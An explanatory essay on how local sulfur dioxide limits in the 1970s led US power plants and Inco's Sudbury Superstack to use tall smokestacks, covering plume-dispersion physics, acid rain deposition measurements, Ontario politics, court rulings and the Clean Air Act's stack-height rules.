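# Tall smokestacks and acid rain: how plants met local air standards by sending sulfur downwind

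## Why did limits on local air pollution lead to taller smokestacks?

In the 1970s many American power plants met new federal limits on sulfur dioxide by building taller smokestacks. The limits applied to the air near the ground, and a tall stack lowers the concentration there because the wind dilutes the gas before much of it comes down. The plants still released the sulfur, but it travelled further, and part of it fell as acid rain after reactions in the air turned the gas into sulfuric acid and sulfates. Similarly, in Canada, the nickel producer Inco built a 381-metre "Superstack" at Sudbury, Ontario, in the early 1970s under provincial rules.

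Sulfur dioxide forms when power plants burn fuel that contains sulfur, as most coal does, or when smelters roast sulfide ores to extract nickel or copper. The gas irritates the lungs and injures plants. High concentrations of sulfur dioxide and smoke together can kill. Enviropedia's *Chimneys and Stacks*, a British reference page, puts the deaths from the London smog of December 1952 at over 4,000. Such disasters are local, and legislators wrote their early laws with local air in mind.

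In the United States, Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act at the end of 1970. Judge Wisdom explained the law's design in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974), a Fifth Circuit federal appeals case about Georgia's pollution rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets ambient standards, which cap the concentration of a pollutant in outdoor air. Each state then writes a state implementation plan showing how it will meet those standards, chiefly through emission limits, which cap what a given source may release. EPA issued the ambient standards on April 30, 1971. States had nine months to submit their plans and, after approval, three years to meet the standards that protect health.

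For sulfur dioxide, those health standards were 0.03 parts per million (ppm) averaged over a year and 0.14 ppm averaged over 24 hours. A further standard, meant to protect such things as crops and materials, allowed 0.5 ppm, or about 1,300 micrograms per cubic metre, over three hours. A site could exceed each short-term level once a year. *Control of Ambient Sulfur Dioxide Concentrations with Tall Stacks*, Dunlap's chapter for a 1975 study by the US National Academies, lists the short-term levels. Its table gives the annual figure as 0.3 ppm, which must be a slip, since a yearly average that high would break the daily limit.

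An ambient standard limits the concentration of a pollutant in the surrounding air, not the amount a plant may emit. State officials therefore used a model of how smoke spreads to calculate the emissions that would keep the air within the standard. The result depended partly on a plant's location. Dunlap notes that Pennsylvania's rules let plants in remote districts emit about eight times as much for the same heat output as plants in the most restricted ones. The result also depended on the height of the stack, which utilities could change. As Judge McGowan explained in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), a plant could lower the local concentration by emitting less or by raising its stack, and after 1970 "many chose the latter route."

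### What height does to the air on the ground

Hot gas keeps rising after it leaves a stack because it is lighter than the surrounding air and comes out fast. The height at which the plume levels off is called the effective stack height, and it can be much greater than the height of the stack itself. GAO's *Air Quality* (2011) cites an atmospheric scientist who said that emissions from a short stack can end up higher than those from a tall one if they are hotter or leave the stack faster.

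From there the wind carries the plume sideways while turbulence spreads it in every direction. Close to the stack the ground is clean, since the plume is still overhead. Further out its lower edge reaches the surface and the concentration climbs to a peak, after which continued spreading thins it out again. The usual model treats the plume's cross-section as a pair of bell curves, one vertical and one horizontal, whose widths grow with distance. At ground level directly downwind it gives

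c = (Q / (π u σy σz)) × exp(−H² / 2σz²)

where c is the concentration in grams per cubic metre, Q the emission rate in grams per second, u the wind speed in metres per second, and H the effective stack height in metres. σy and σz are the horizontal and vertical widths of the plume (strictly, standard deviations), also in metres. If the ratio of the two widths stays constant as the plume travels, the peak comes where σz equals H/√2, and substituting that back gives the peak concentration C:

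C = (2Q / (π e u H²)) × (σz/σy)

with e the constant 2.718. Emissions enter this formula in simple proportion, but height enters as a square. Halving the emissions halves the peak. Doubling the effective height cuts it to a quarter.

Suppose a plant emits 2,000 grams of sulfur dioxide a second, roughly what 400 megawatts of coal capacity would release under Pennsylvania's loosest limit. If the wind blows at 5 metres a second, σz/σy is 0.5 and the effective height is 100 metres, the peak is about 4,700 micrograms per cubic metre, far above a limit of 1,300. The owner can meet that limit by cutting emissions about 72% with the same stack, or by raising the effective height to about 190 metres with the same emissions. At 200 metres, the peak is about 1,170.

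Far downwind, the first equation gives nearly the same concentration for the short stack and the tall one, because the plume has spread until σz is much larger than H and the exponential term is close to 1. A 72% cut in emissions, by contrast, lowers the modeled concentration by 72% everywhere.

These calculations are textbook simplifications, so the numbers are rough. The width ratio actually varies with distance and weather, and a plume that would pass above flat ground can hit a hill. The model also ignores sulfur deposited on the ground along the way. The usual values for plume widths describe averages over about ten minutes to an hour, but the limit of 1,300 is a three-hour average. A shifting wind would spread out the peak over that time, so the example somewhat overstates the violation. Dunlap reports a more troublesome exception from modelling by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA),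 a federally owned utility. When a stable layer of air traps the plume beneath it, extra height hardly matters unless the plume breaks through the layer.

Still, the utilities had good evidence that taller stacks reduced pollution near their plants. TVA expected that its Kingston plant would have to curb emissions on 55 days a year to meet the standards with its nine stacks of 250 to 300 feet, but on no days with two 1,000-foot stacks. At TVA's Paradise plant in Kentucky, monitors recorded 10 three-hour and 8 daily readings above the later federal levels between April 1963 and September 1969. TVA then added a third generating unit with an 800-foot stack, which raised the plant's capacity by 82%, and began to reduce output in bad weather. Over the next four and a half years, the monitors recorded four three-hour readings above those levels and no daily ones. The local air had improved even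 though the plant could now burn far more coal. The stack's effect can't be separated from that of the output cuts, but the cuts were small, averaging 13 days a year for under four hours at a time.

### Georgia writes the choice into its rules

Georgia's 1972 plan tied each source's sulfur dioxide limit directly to the height of its smokestack, rather than using height only as an input to a model. A plant with a taller stack could legally emit more. A similar rule applied to soot and dust. EPA approved both rules on May 31, 1972.

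According to a footnote in the Fifth Circuit case, Georgia's officials considered the "economics and efficiency" of sulfur-removal equipment too uncertain to build a rule on, so for existing sources they set no limit based on a boiler's size or a factory's throughput. They instead used a stack-height formula, which they presented as a safeguard that would restrict plants whose stacks were too short for the sulfur they emitted. For a plant over the limit, the plan listed two remedies, "SO(2) removal or stack height extension," with no stated preference between them.

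The Fifth Circuit opinion cites the formula by its rule number, 270-5-24-.02(2)(g), but does not print it. The plume equation suggests one form such a rule could take. With C fixed at the legal limit, the permitted emissions, Q, grow with the square of the effective height. The plant in the example above could emit about 555 grams a second at 100 metres and 2,220 at 200. Georgia may have used a different formula, but any formula that permits more emissions at greater heights gives a plant's owner the same reason to build a taller stack.

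Georgia capped the sulfur content of the fuel that plants could burn, in addition to relying on stack height. Since fuel-burning produced nearly all of the state's sulfur dioxide, the cap held emissions down somewhat. EPA had never formally determined whether the cap alone could have met the ambient standards, and the judges ordered it to do so when they ruled against the stack-height strategy in 1974. Georgia has since reversed its position on stack height. The State of Georgia's *Emission Standards* (2026) requires regulators to ignore any part of a post-1970 stack above the height that good engineering practice calls for.

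### Stacks against scrubbers

For a coal plant, the sulfur removal option of Georgia's two meant installing a scrubber. A scrubber passes the exhaust through a slurry of lime or limestone, which binds the sulfur before the gas reaches the stack. A plant could also switch to low-sulfur coal, but that was scarce. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Thomas* (1988), Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit called dispersion "considerably cheaper" than cutting emissions, at least up to a point, and figures from the time support this.

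TVA estimated that five new stacks, each 800 to 1,000 feet high, would cost $47 million. With monitoring networks and coal-handling changes, its whole programme for nine plants would cost $60 million, or $3.80 per kilowatt of capacity. Dunlap thought $4 to $10 was a better range for an average plant, since TVA's plants were unusually large and it had not counted the cost of reserve capacity. The nearest comparison for scrubbers is a much later estimate, cited by GAO, of $215 to $330 per kilowatt in 2007 for a full set of controls, including equipment that catches particles and nitrogen oxides. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1974 and 2007, so that is about $50 to $80 in 1974 dollars. The comparison is crude, but the gap is wide enough that even substantial corrections would not close it. Stacks also seemed cheaper to run. Opponents of scrubbers said that they consumed 5 to 7% of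 a plant's power, while TVA expected that, with the new stacks, its bad-weather cutbacks would reduce average output by 0.13%.

A utility in 1973 could also reasonably doubt that a scrubber would work reliably. *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* (1975), an Environmental Law Reporter article that firmly supported EPA, conceded that working scrubbers had not consistently met their target of being available 90% of the time, and that plants in cities struggled to dispose of the sludge. Judges and officials disagreed about whether the technology was ready for use. In September 1973, a federal appeals court accepted that it was "adequately demonstrated" but sent EPA back to study the sludge. Five months later, a Pennsylvania state court found that scrubbers were "available in theory only." In Ohio, hearing examiners advised the state's environmental agency in September 1974 that scrubbers were not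 feasible. The agency's director decided in December that they were, but declined to require them until he had more data on the air around the plants.

Under Donald C. Cook, American Electric Power, the country's largest privately owned utility, spent $3.5 million in 1974 on full-page newspaper and news magazine advertisements that attacked scrubbers and the case for requiring them. The Environmental Law Reporter called the advertisements strident and sometimes misleading, and the chairman of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality protested publicly.

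The argument behind the advertising was better than its reputation. According to Dunlap, TVA, the Federal Energy Administration and American Electric Power argued that tall stacks, combined with emission cutbacks in bad weather, could meet the ambient standards for sulfur dioxide, sometimes in places where the existing emission limits would not. They also argued that tall stacks produced no sludge and let the country burn its plentiful coal at once, while cleaner fuels were short. If EPA believed that sulfates forming far downwind were harming people, they said, it should set an ambient standard for sulfates through the procedure Congress had laid down, and regulate to that standard. Several federal agencies found this persuasive, and the Department of Commerce proposed amending the Clean Air Act to make tall stacks with weather-based cutbacks a permanent means of compliance.

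The last point about sulfates is strong. Congress had told EPA to specify the concentrations that mattered, EPA had done so, and the utilities could meet them. The argument is weaker in its use of uncertainty. EPA's scientists admitted that their data on long-range transport were poor, and the industry treated this as a reason to allow the emissions until better data arrived. But with such poor data, nobody could show that the exported sulfur was harmless. Dunlap, who took neither side, suggested rejecting tall stacks as a permanent solution because of the possible harm, but accepting them in some places while utilities installed scrubbers.

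The complaint that scrubbers were unreliable soon began to weaken. By early 1975 the number of scrubbers that utilities were operating, building or planning had more than doubled in a year to almost 100, though this count reflects utilities' expectations more than the number of working scrubbers. In November 1974 the White House's Energy Resources Council had agreed with EPA that coal plants should eventually install scrubbers, while supporting a delay in the deadline from 1977 to 1985.

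### How much of the building did the law cause?

GAO defines a tall stack as one of 500 feet (152 metres) or more. It reports that the number of stacks above that height in the United States rose from 2 in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985, as plants built them to help meet the ambient standards.

The first figure cannot be right as stated, because the Paradise plant alone had three tall stacks by September 1969, two of 600 feet and one of 800 feet. American Electric Power also designed 825-foot stacks for its Cardinal plant in the 1960s. An encyclopedia entry, *Tall Stacks*, dates the first American stacks over 1,000 feet to about 1966, though it is a weaker source than TVA's inventory.

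The 1985 figure is better supported. GAO found that of the 284 tall stacks operating at coal plants in 2010, 46% had entered service before 1980 and another 28% during the 1980s. That makes about 210 by the end of the decade, not counting any that had closed before 2010. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported a similar number from environmentalists in the National Clean Air Coalition, who cited a Natural Resources Defense Council finding that 212 generating units opened since 1970 used tall stacks. But that is a count of units, and several units can share one stack. A utility spokesman called the coalition's claims "blatantly false." The number of tall stacks can also fall while their height increases. At the Kammer plant in West Virginia, a single 900-foot stack replaced two 600-foot ones in 1978, according to an EPA memo by Sydnor (1986). The number of tall stacks therefore increased greatly,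 but from a starting point higher than 2.

It is harder to say how much the Clean Air Act contributed to the use of taller stacks, because engineers had favoured them for years before Congress acted. Some height is ordinary good practice because wind passing over a building creates turbulence behind it, and this downwash can drag the plume from a short stack straight to the ground. Larger plants needed taller stacks to keep the local air equally clean. Britain also turned to tall stacks, under different legislation. In 1961 a minister told Parliament that removing sulfur oxides was "impracticable in the present state of knowledge" and that the chief inspector was concentrating on "disposal of waste gases at high level" (Hansard, 1961). According to Enviropedia, Britain's 1968 Clean Air Act made tall chimneys a basic principle. In the same decade, American Electric Power's engineers were arguing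 that high stacks made emission standards unnecessary.

In *A Proposed Canadian Standard for Estimating Atmospheric Dispersion of Combustion Source Pollution*, written in 1968, Whaley expected public concern to bring stricter limits on ambient air pollution, and therefore offered engineers a quick graphical method for calculating how high a chimney should be.

So the practice predates the law, and some of those 180 stacks would surely have been built without it. New plants are poor evidence of the law's effect because they needed a stack of some kind anyway, and those built between 1971 and 1978 also faced a direct federal cap of 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, whatever the height of their stacks. Older plants that replaced working stacks are better evidence. TVA's five new stacks were to replace 25 shorter ones at three existing plants, and TVA justified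 them by citing the days on which the plants would otherwise violate the ambient standards. It is hard to see why a utility would have paid for that in 1974 without the standards. No one seems to have estimated what share of the national total such cases make up.

It may be more useful to compare the limits on local air pollution with a different law than with no law at all. Without any limits, a utility had little reason to buy a scrubber or build a 1,000-foot stack. If the law had instead limited emissions regardless of stack height, a utility could still have built a tall stack to avoid downwash or placate the neighbours, but it would also have had to reduce its sulfur emissions.

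## Where did the sulfur go, and how much acid rain did tall stacks add?

Sulfur leaves a smokestack mostly as sulfur dioxide, a gas that reactions in the air turn into sulfuric acid over hours and days. Rain washes out the gas poorly but the acid well. In clear air, the reactions begin with hydroxyl radicals, highly reactive molecules that form in sunlight. A radical attaches to the gas, oxygen converts the product to sulfur trioxide, and the trioxide combines with water vapour to make tiny droplets of acid. Inside clouds, the gas dissolves in water droplets, where hydrogen peroxide or ozone oxidises it. Some sulfur dioxide reaches leaves, soil and lakes before it reacts, and turns to acid there. Scientists call this dry deposition, and the term "acid rain" usually includes it.

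Sulfur dioxide turns into sulfate slowly. *Post-Superstack Sudbury Smelter Emissions and Their Fate in the Atmosphere* (Chan and Lusis, 1985) reviewed the Ontario environment ministry's studies of the Sudbury smelters, which included flights through the Superstack's plume. The gas converted at about 1% an hour or less, and no more than 10% of the sulfur had converted by 100 kilometres out. At 1% an hour, half of the gas would remain after almost three days if none came down on the way. A wind of 5 metres a second would have carried it about 1,250 kilometres by then. Rain removes 30 to 40% of the sulfate an hour.

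A higher release keeps the gas in the air longer, mainly by keeping it away from the ground. Chan and Lusis estimated that the land around Sudbury took up sulfur dioxide at 0.3 centimetres a second, meaning that each second the surface absorbed the gas in the lowest 0.3 centimetres of air. At that rate, a plume mixed evenly through the lowest 100 metres would lose about 11% of its gas an hour, and one mixed through 1,000 metres would lose about 1%. A plume floating above a stable layer of air loses almost none. These figures are rough, since the uptake rate varies with the vegetation and the weather. Winds are also generally faster higher up, so they carry the gas further in the same time. On a sunny day, though, rising air soon mixes the plumes of short and tall stacks through the same deep layer, and from then on they travel alike.

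### Sudbury before the Superstack

Sudbury's ore contains about eight parts sulfur for every part nickel, and early miners drove off the sulfur by roasting the ore outdoors. Workers piled logs about 10 feet high, put ore on top and let the heap burn for months, according to Quentin Smith, an engineer at Vale, which took over Inco in 2006 (Be Giant, *How to bring a ravaged landscape back from the dead*, 2026).

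The fumes lay close to the ground and killed crops. Ross (1979), in *The Arrogance of Inco*, recounts that farmers filed a wave of damage suits in 1915, and that the nickel companies accused the farmers of taking up land to claim damages. Ontario sided with the companies. It withdrew whole townships from sale to settlers, and the deeds to the remaining lots barred buyers from suing over smoke.

Smelters with stacks replaced the roasting heaps in the 1920s and 1930s, and the damage spread. In 1972 the Science Council of Canada reported that trees up to 30 miles away were severely injured and at least 32 lakes had no fish. *The Past, Present and Future of Sudbury's Lakes*, by Pearson, Gunn and Keller, traces acidity further back using algae preserved in the mud of 22 lakes. Different species tolerate different acidities, so the remains show roughly how acid each lake was when they settled.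 The lakes began to acidify around 1930, when the first tall stacks went up at Copper Cliff, Inco's smelter site, and the acidification worsened until the 1970s. Much of the harm to Sudbury's lakes therefore predates the Superstack.

### An interim measure

By 1970 Inco was releasing about 6,000 short tons of sulfur dioxide a day, or 2 million tonnes a year. That year an Ontario control order required the company to cut its emissions to 750 tons a day, with the Superstack as a stopgap. Allan Lawrence, the province's mines minister, said in 1969 that the stack had seemed "idiotic" to him until he was convinced it was temporary. In the same decade Ontario also set "point-of-impingement" standards, which applied where a plume reached the ground and, like the American ambient standards, favoured tall stacks.

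The Superstack went into service in August 1972. Inco also cut its emissions to 3,600 tons a day, three years ahead of the deadline for that cut, according to a government member in the debate recorded in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *31st Parliament, 3rd Session* (1979). An Inco budget document from 1975 set out further cuts, to 1,500 tons a day by December 1979, at a cost of $299 million. That year the company told the ministry that the estimated cost had risen from $200 million to at least $300 million, and argued that a programme that made no commercial sense was "in fact not technologically feasible." In July 1976 it offered to reach 3,100 tons a day by the end of 1980, for about $160 million, if it could return to 3,800 in the meantime. The minister refused the increase. On August 24, 1978, Ontario settled for 3,600 tons, the level Inco had already reached.

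Floyd Laughren, a Sudbury-area member of the opposition New Democrats, complained that Inco had earned $1.4 billion in the eight years to 1978 and invested over $1 billion of it abroad. Government members replied that reaching 1,500 tons would actually cost about three times Inco's estimate and that a 750-ton limit would eliminate 6,500 jobs.

Roy Aitken, an executive vice-president of Inco, defended the stack in a speech quoted in The Northern Miner's *Inco Cleans Up*. He said it had replaced three shorter stacks to ensure "minimum, harmless ground-level concentrations" and had given Sudbury some of the cleanest air in Ontario. He thought its notoriety had obscured a 70% fall in Inco's emissions since the mid-1960s. That figure is about right for the late 1980s, though most of the reduction came from changes other than the stack.

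Elie Martel, another New Democrat from the area, had opposed the stack from the start because, he said, it would "cause the destruction somewhere else." Laughren had supported it because it would spread the sulfur beyond Sudbury. He told the Legislative Assembly of Ontario that the rest of the province would never care about the sulfur while only Sudbury had to breathe it. By 1979 owners of summer homes on Georgian Bay and Lake Rosseau, some of them powerful business and political figures, were complaining about acid rain.

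### What fell within 40 kilometres

From 1973 to 1977 the Superstack released between 1.07 and 1.17 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. To find out where it went, the ministry ran two networks of rain and snow collectors from mid-1978 to May 1980. One gathered monthly samples up to 150 kilometres from Sudbury, and the other gathered daily samples within about 50 kilometres. The researchers sorted the daily samples by the type of weather front and by whether each collector was downwind of the smelter, which let them separate Inco's contribution from sulfur from elsewhere. They had no practical way to measure dry deposition, so they calculated it by multiplying concentrations in the air by estimated uptake rates, such as the 0.3 centimetres a second given above.

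During a typical storm, rain or snow brought down about 0.7% of Inco's sulfur within 40 kilometres of the smelter. Dry deposition accounted for about 0.17%. Assuming rain on one day in three, the researchers estimated that the two routes together left roughly a quarter of 1% of the year's sulfur in that circle. The dry figure is less certain, but even if it were several times too low, nearly all the sulfur would still have landed outside the circle or stayed in the air. Earlier sampling directly beneath the plume had also found less than 1% coming down in rain within 50 kilometres.

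Storms did, however, bring down essentially all of the copper within the same 40 kilometres, along with 68% of the iron and about a third of the nickel. These metals travel in fairly coarse particles, which rain catches easily and which also settle on their own. The Superstack could therefore carry most of its sulfur out of the district while dropping its copper there.

The stack did not always keep the sulfur away from the ground, either. On warm summer days the plume began to loop up and down in mid-morning and first touched the ground 3 to 10 kilometres away. Half-hour readings there typically reached 0.1 to 0.3 parts per million. Chan and Lusis judged a tall stack inadequate in such weather, which is hard to reconcile with Aitken's word "harmless."

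The most direct evidence on the effect of the stack's height comes from a network that measured deposition from 1970 to 1974, before and after the Superstack opened. Afterwards, less sulfate, iron, copper and nickel fell near the smelter, but they were spread over a larger area. The Northern Miner's *Canadian smelters succeed in clearing the air* reports that local sulfur deposition has fallen by as much as 75% since 1972. However, the same article puts the Sudbury smelters' emissions at 2.2 million tonnes a year for 1950–72 and 600,000 for 1979–85. This 73% drop in emissions could account for nearly all of the local improvement, even without a taller stack.

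Even if the Superstack caused the entire fourfold drop in the share of sulfur landing within 40 kilometres, to a quarter of 1%, that share had been only about 1% before. The uptake rates above allow for a larger share. In a wind of 5 metres a second, a plume trapped in the lowest 100 metres would take just over two hours to travel 40 kilometres and would lose about a fifth of its gas on the way. That is close to a worst case, and even then most of the sulfur would have left the area.

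### What happened when the smelters closed

Inco's smelter closed for maintenance in the summer of 1978, and a strike then shut it from September 16 until June 7, 1979. Precipitation across the monthly network's stations averaged 3.4 milligrams of sulfate per litre from June 1978 to May 1979, when Inco was mostly closed. The average was the same over the following twelve months, and acidity barely changed. A government member cited the strike in the 1979 debate to argue that Inco was not the cause of the province's acid rain.

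The comparison can't support a conclusion that strong. Even within 40 kilometres, Inco supplied only about 8% of the sulfur in rain and snow when it was running, and year-to-year differences in weather could easily hide a change that small. In 1980, the second year of the comparison, the Superstack also released only 733,000 tonnes, about two-thirds of its usual output in the mid-1970s. The network did pick up copper and nickel near the smelter when it reopened, so it could detect a strong local signal. The sulfur result rules out a dominant role for Inco in the area's rain, but not a modest one.

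Rain samples also miss part of Inco's contribution because they exclude dry deposition. Inco accounted for about 25% of the dry deposition of sulfur near the smelter. The ministry had estimated that 80% of the acid rain in Muskoka, a lake district north of Toronto, came from outside Ontario. Gaunt, an opposition member, objected that the research behind that figure had never measured dry deposition.

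A second closure, from June 1982 to March 1983, was a better test. It shut both Sudbury smelters, Inco's and the smaller one owned by Falconbridge. Ontario's environment ministry used weather analysis and modelling to estimate that, when operating, the smelters typically contributed less than 15% of wet sulfate deposition at the Ontario sites it studied. Their share of dry sulfur deposition was about 10 to 20% in central and northeastern Ontario and less than 10% elsewhere.

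An earlier ministry model had given a higher figure, up to 30% of the sulfur in rain across most of central Ontario, but it was based on mid-1970s emissions. By 1980–81 the Superstack was releasing about 40% less, and reducing the smelters' contribution by the same proportion would lower the 30% to about 20%. The 30% was also the top of the model's range, so the two estimates differ less than they first appear to.

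A stack could export nearly all of its sulfur and still be a minor source of acid rain in the places downwind, because the sulfur spread over a huge area and mixed with sulfur from many other sources. In 1980 eastern Canada emitted about 3.8 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, and members of the legislature heard that the United States emitted about five times as much as Canada. The Superstack's 733,000 tonnes were almost a fifth of eastern Canada's emissions, an enormous amount for a single chimney, but only around 3% of the two countries' combined total.

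### Height and total emissions

The effect of American stacks is harder to assess. In 2011 GAO asked government modellers, atmospheric scientists and utility engineers how much stack height added to the pollution that crosses state lines. They agreed that height contributes but struggled to separate its effect from that of total emissions, the weather and other factors. GAO found little research on the question. EPA staff had used their regional model, which took stack height as an input, to study cuts in emissions, but had never run it to isolate the effect of height. A run with the same emissions and shorter stacks would have given at least a rough answer.

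Critics of tall stacks say that height changed where sulfur was deposited. This happened at Sudbury, where less sulfur fell near the smelter and more fell elsewhere. But the measurements suggest that height changed where only a small part of the sulfur landed, perhaps 1% and very unlikely more than 20%, at least within 40 kilometres. The same physics applies to American power plants, so most of their sulfur would probably have travelled a long way from shorter stacks too, though the proportion would vary with the site.

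The second claim is that accepting tall stacks let total emissions stay high, and it involves much larger amounts. In 1978 Ontario allowed Inco to emit 3,600 tons a day, although it had originally demanded a limit of 750. The difference comes to about 940,000 tonnes a year, or 79% of what Inco was permitted to emit. If the Superstack made that concession possible, it increased acid rain far more by keeping emissions high than by lifting the plume.

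Whether it did depends on what Ontario would have done without it. Falconbridge offers a partial comparison. According to Ross, its smelter was too close to Sudbury's airport for a giant stack, so when the province demanded cuts, the company changed its smelting process and captured sulfur instead. The new roaster gave off sulfur dioxide concentrated enough to make sulfuric acid, and sales of the acid almost covered the cost of the process. But Falconbridge was much smaller than Inco, and Ross concedes that if Inco had done the same, it would probably have flooded the market for acid.

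Ontario also might not have been tougher on Inco if the smoke had stayed in Sudbury. The province had tolerated far worse local air for half a century and had taken away landowners' right to sue. Laughren may have been right that the sulfur had to reach the cottage lakes before anyone in power would act. If so, the stack helped delay the cuts in the 1970s and later helped create the pressure for them. The evidence for the delay is stronger, because Ontario had set a 750-ton target and dropped it while the "interim" stack kept Sudbury's air tolerable.

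### The cuts, the lakes and the demolition

Ontario returned to emission limits in 1985, with control orders for its four largest sources. Inco had to cut its emissions to 265,000 tonnes a year by 1994 and planned to spend $494 million to do so. Before smelting, it used magnets to remove more of the pyrrhotite, an iron sulfide that holds much of the ore's sulfur. New furnaces fed with pure oxygen produced a more concentrated gas, which the company could turn into acid or liquid sulfur dioxide. Both methods built on the oxygen furnace and magnetic separation that Inco had developed in the 1950s.

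The table gives the limits in common units. Inco's 1994 limit was close to the 750 tons a day that Ontario had ordered in 1970.

| Date | Emissions, limit or target | Short tons a day | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Inco's emissions at the time of the order | 6,000 | 2.0 million |
| 1970 | Target in the order | 750 | 250,000 |
| 1978 | Limit that Ontario reaffirmed | 3,600 | 1.2 million |
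| 1994 | Limit under the later control orders | 800 | 265,000 |
| About 2007 | Limit | 530 | 175,000 |
| 2015 | Target | 200 | 66,000 |

The lakes have recovered unevenly. In the 1980s an estimated 7,000 lakes in a 17,000-square-kilometre area around Sudbury had a pH of 6.0 or below, the level at which sensitive species begin to suffer. In 1996 a survey of 123 Sudbury lakes found 24 still below 6.0, and Pearson and colleagues report that the number has kept falling. Distance from the smelter did not predict damage well, because the rock around some lakes neutralised the acid. Small, isolated lakes have been slow to improve, and copper and nickel remain in the sediment. As Sudbury's own emissions fell, a larger share of the sulfur reaching the lakes came from the northeastern United States.

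Capturing the sulfur eventually made the Superstack unnecessary. By about 2007, so little gas was entering the stack that Inco needed four gas burners and three large fans to push it out, according to Northern Ontario Business. Vale then spent about $1 billion on a project that removed another 100,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. Metals Wire's *Vale Base Metals Begins Multi-Year Dismantling of Iconic Stacks* (2024) reports that this brought emissions to 30% below the provincial standard and that the Superstack has stood idle since 2020. Even so, the Environmental Registry of Ontario's *Regulation for the nickel smelting and refining industry* says that neither Sudbury smelter would meet the stricter local air standard for sulfur dioxide due in 2023, so the province wrote separate rules for the industry.

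Vale planned to start taking the Superstack down in August 2025, and crews resumed work in April 2026. By August 26 they had lowered it from 381 metres to 278. MacDonald (2026) reported in *About 330 feet have been chopped from the top of Sudbury's Superstack* that in late October Vale was preparing to continue the demolition through the winter.

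## How did US law respond, and did the response work?

The courts acted on tall stacks before Congress did. The environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a second group and two citizens challenged EPA's approval of Georgia's plan, which let plants with taller stacks emit more. In May 1973, two days before the hearing, EPA wrote to Georgia's governor, Jimmy Carter, withdrawing its approval of the stack-height rules. Its lawyers then argued that the judges had nothing left to decide. The judges disagreed, because EPA had objected only to "unrestricted" increases in height. That September, EPA proposed letting large, isolated plants build stacks above the usual height if they also adopted other dispersion controls.

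The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974) depended on how the court read the 1970 act's requirement that state plans include "emission limitations" and "such other measures as may be necessary" to meet the ambient standards. An EPA staff paper had described two readings. On the narrow reading, a state could use any means that met the standards, so tall stacks were as acceptable as scrubbers. On the broad reading, which considered the act as a whole, a state had to cut emissions first and could use other measures only where sufficient cuts were unavailable or infeasible.

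The judges chose the broad reading. Elsewhere in the act, Congress had told EPA to set emission standards for new plants and for hazardous pollutants, without offering dispersion as an alternative. It had also left out wording from earlier bills that would have accepted "equivalent measures" in place of emission standards. The judges gave most weight to a provision that lets citizens sue polluters who violate an emission limit. They reasoned that if a state could rely on dispersion instead, it could prevent citizens from enforcing its plan. That argument fits Georgia poorly, since its stack-height rule set a maximum emission for each plant, which citizens could presumably have enforced.

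The court also argued that dispersion moves pollution downwind into air that was already cleaner than the standards, which the judges read the act as protecting. This argument had weaker legal support. The act never stated such a policy expressly, and in 1973 the Supreme Court had let a ruling for the policy stand only because the justices divided equally.

The Fifth Circuit left two ways for a state to keep tall stacks in its plan. The state could show that its emission limits would meet the ambient standards without the stacks, or that no feasible limits would meet the standards and it had already required the largest cuts achievable. Two other federal appeals courts followed this approach in 1975. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's Georgia decision that year, but on other issues.

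NRDC soon returned to court and asked the judges to hold EPA's administrator in contempt for not carrying out the ruling. EPA had re-examined Georgia's plan and found its sulfur limits adequate without tall stacks, but had still counted some stack height in reaching that conclusion. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1976), the judges accepted this. Plants received full credit for tall stacks that they had built, begun or contracted for by the time Georgia filed its plan. They received partial credit, based on the industry's median stack height before the Clean Air Act, for stacks contracted for between then and the 1974 ruling. The judges thought it unfair to penalise companies for money they had already committed. As a result, Georgia's limits still depended partly on tall stacks.

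EPA's national guidelines of February 1976 were also generous. A plant could count a stack of any height toward meeting local air standards if it had installed the best available control technology, or if that technology would be "economically unreasonable or technologically unsound." Senator Edmund Muskie, who sponsored the 1970 act, complained that polluters could meet "minimal" control requirements and then use taller stacks in place of further cuts. "Minimal" was too harsh a description of the best available technology, but the exception left much room to argue about which costs were unreasonable.

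### A limit on credit

In August 1977 Congress added section 123 to the Clean Air Act, which changed how states calculate emission limits. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, stack height beyond good engineering practice must not affect the limit "in any manner," and neither must "any other dispersion technique," such as reducing output in bad weather. The section does not prohibit tall stacks, and it forbids EPA to restrict their height, but building higher gives an owner no right to emit more.

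Congress defined good engineering practice as the height needed to keep downwash from causing excessive concentrations close to the plant. The D.C. Circuit explained in the 1983 *Sierra Club* case that Congress refused credit above that height for three reasons. Dispersion moved pollution elsewhere, sometimes to clean areas, without reducing it. Legislators linked long-distance transport to acid rain, particularly in the Northeast and Canada. They also thought emission cutbacks timed to the weather were unreliable and nearly impossible to enforce.

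The section exempts stack heights that existed before December 31, 1970. Congress gave no general exemption to stacks built between then and 1977, because it believed the 1970 act had already ruled out reliance on them. It did exempt stacks at certain federal coal plants that opened before July 1957, if the plants had awarded the stack contracts before February 8, 1974. The eCFR's *Stack height provisions*, the federal regulation as it stood in July 2026, withdraws the pre-1971 exemption from plants that have since undergone major modification. Otherwise, an owner can replace an old stack and keep the credit for its height.

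EPA's regulations give every plant credit for at least 65 metres. Above that, the credited height usually comes from a formula:

- for stacks in existence on January 12, 1979: 2.5H
- for newer stacks: H + 1.5L

Here H is the height of the nearby structure that disturbs the wind, usually the boiler house, and L is the lesser of its height and width. The two formulas give the same result for a building wider than it is tall. The newer one gives a lower result for a narrow tower, which causes less downwash. For a tower 60 metres high and 20 metres wide, the older formula allows a 150-metre stack and the newer one allows a 90-metre stack. An owner who wants credit for a taller stack than the formula allows must show the need with a field study or a scale model in a wind tunnel or water tank.

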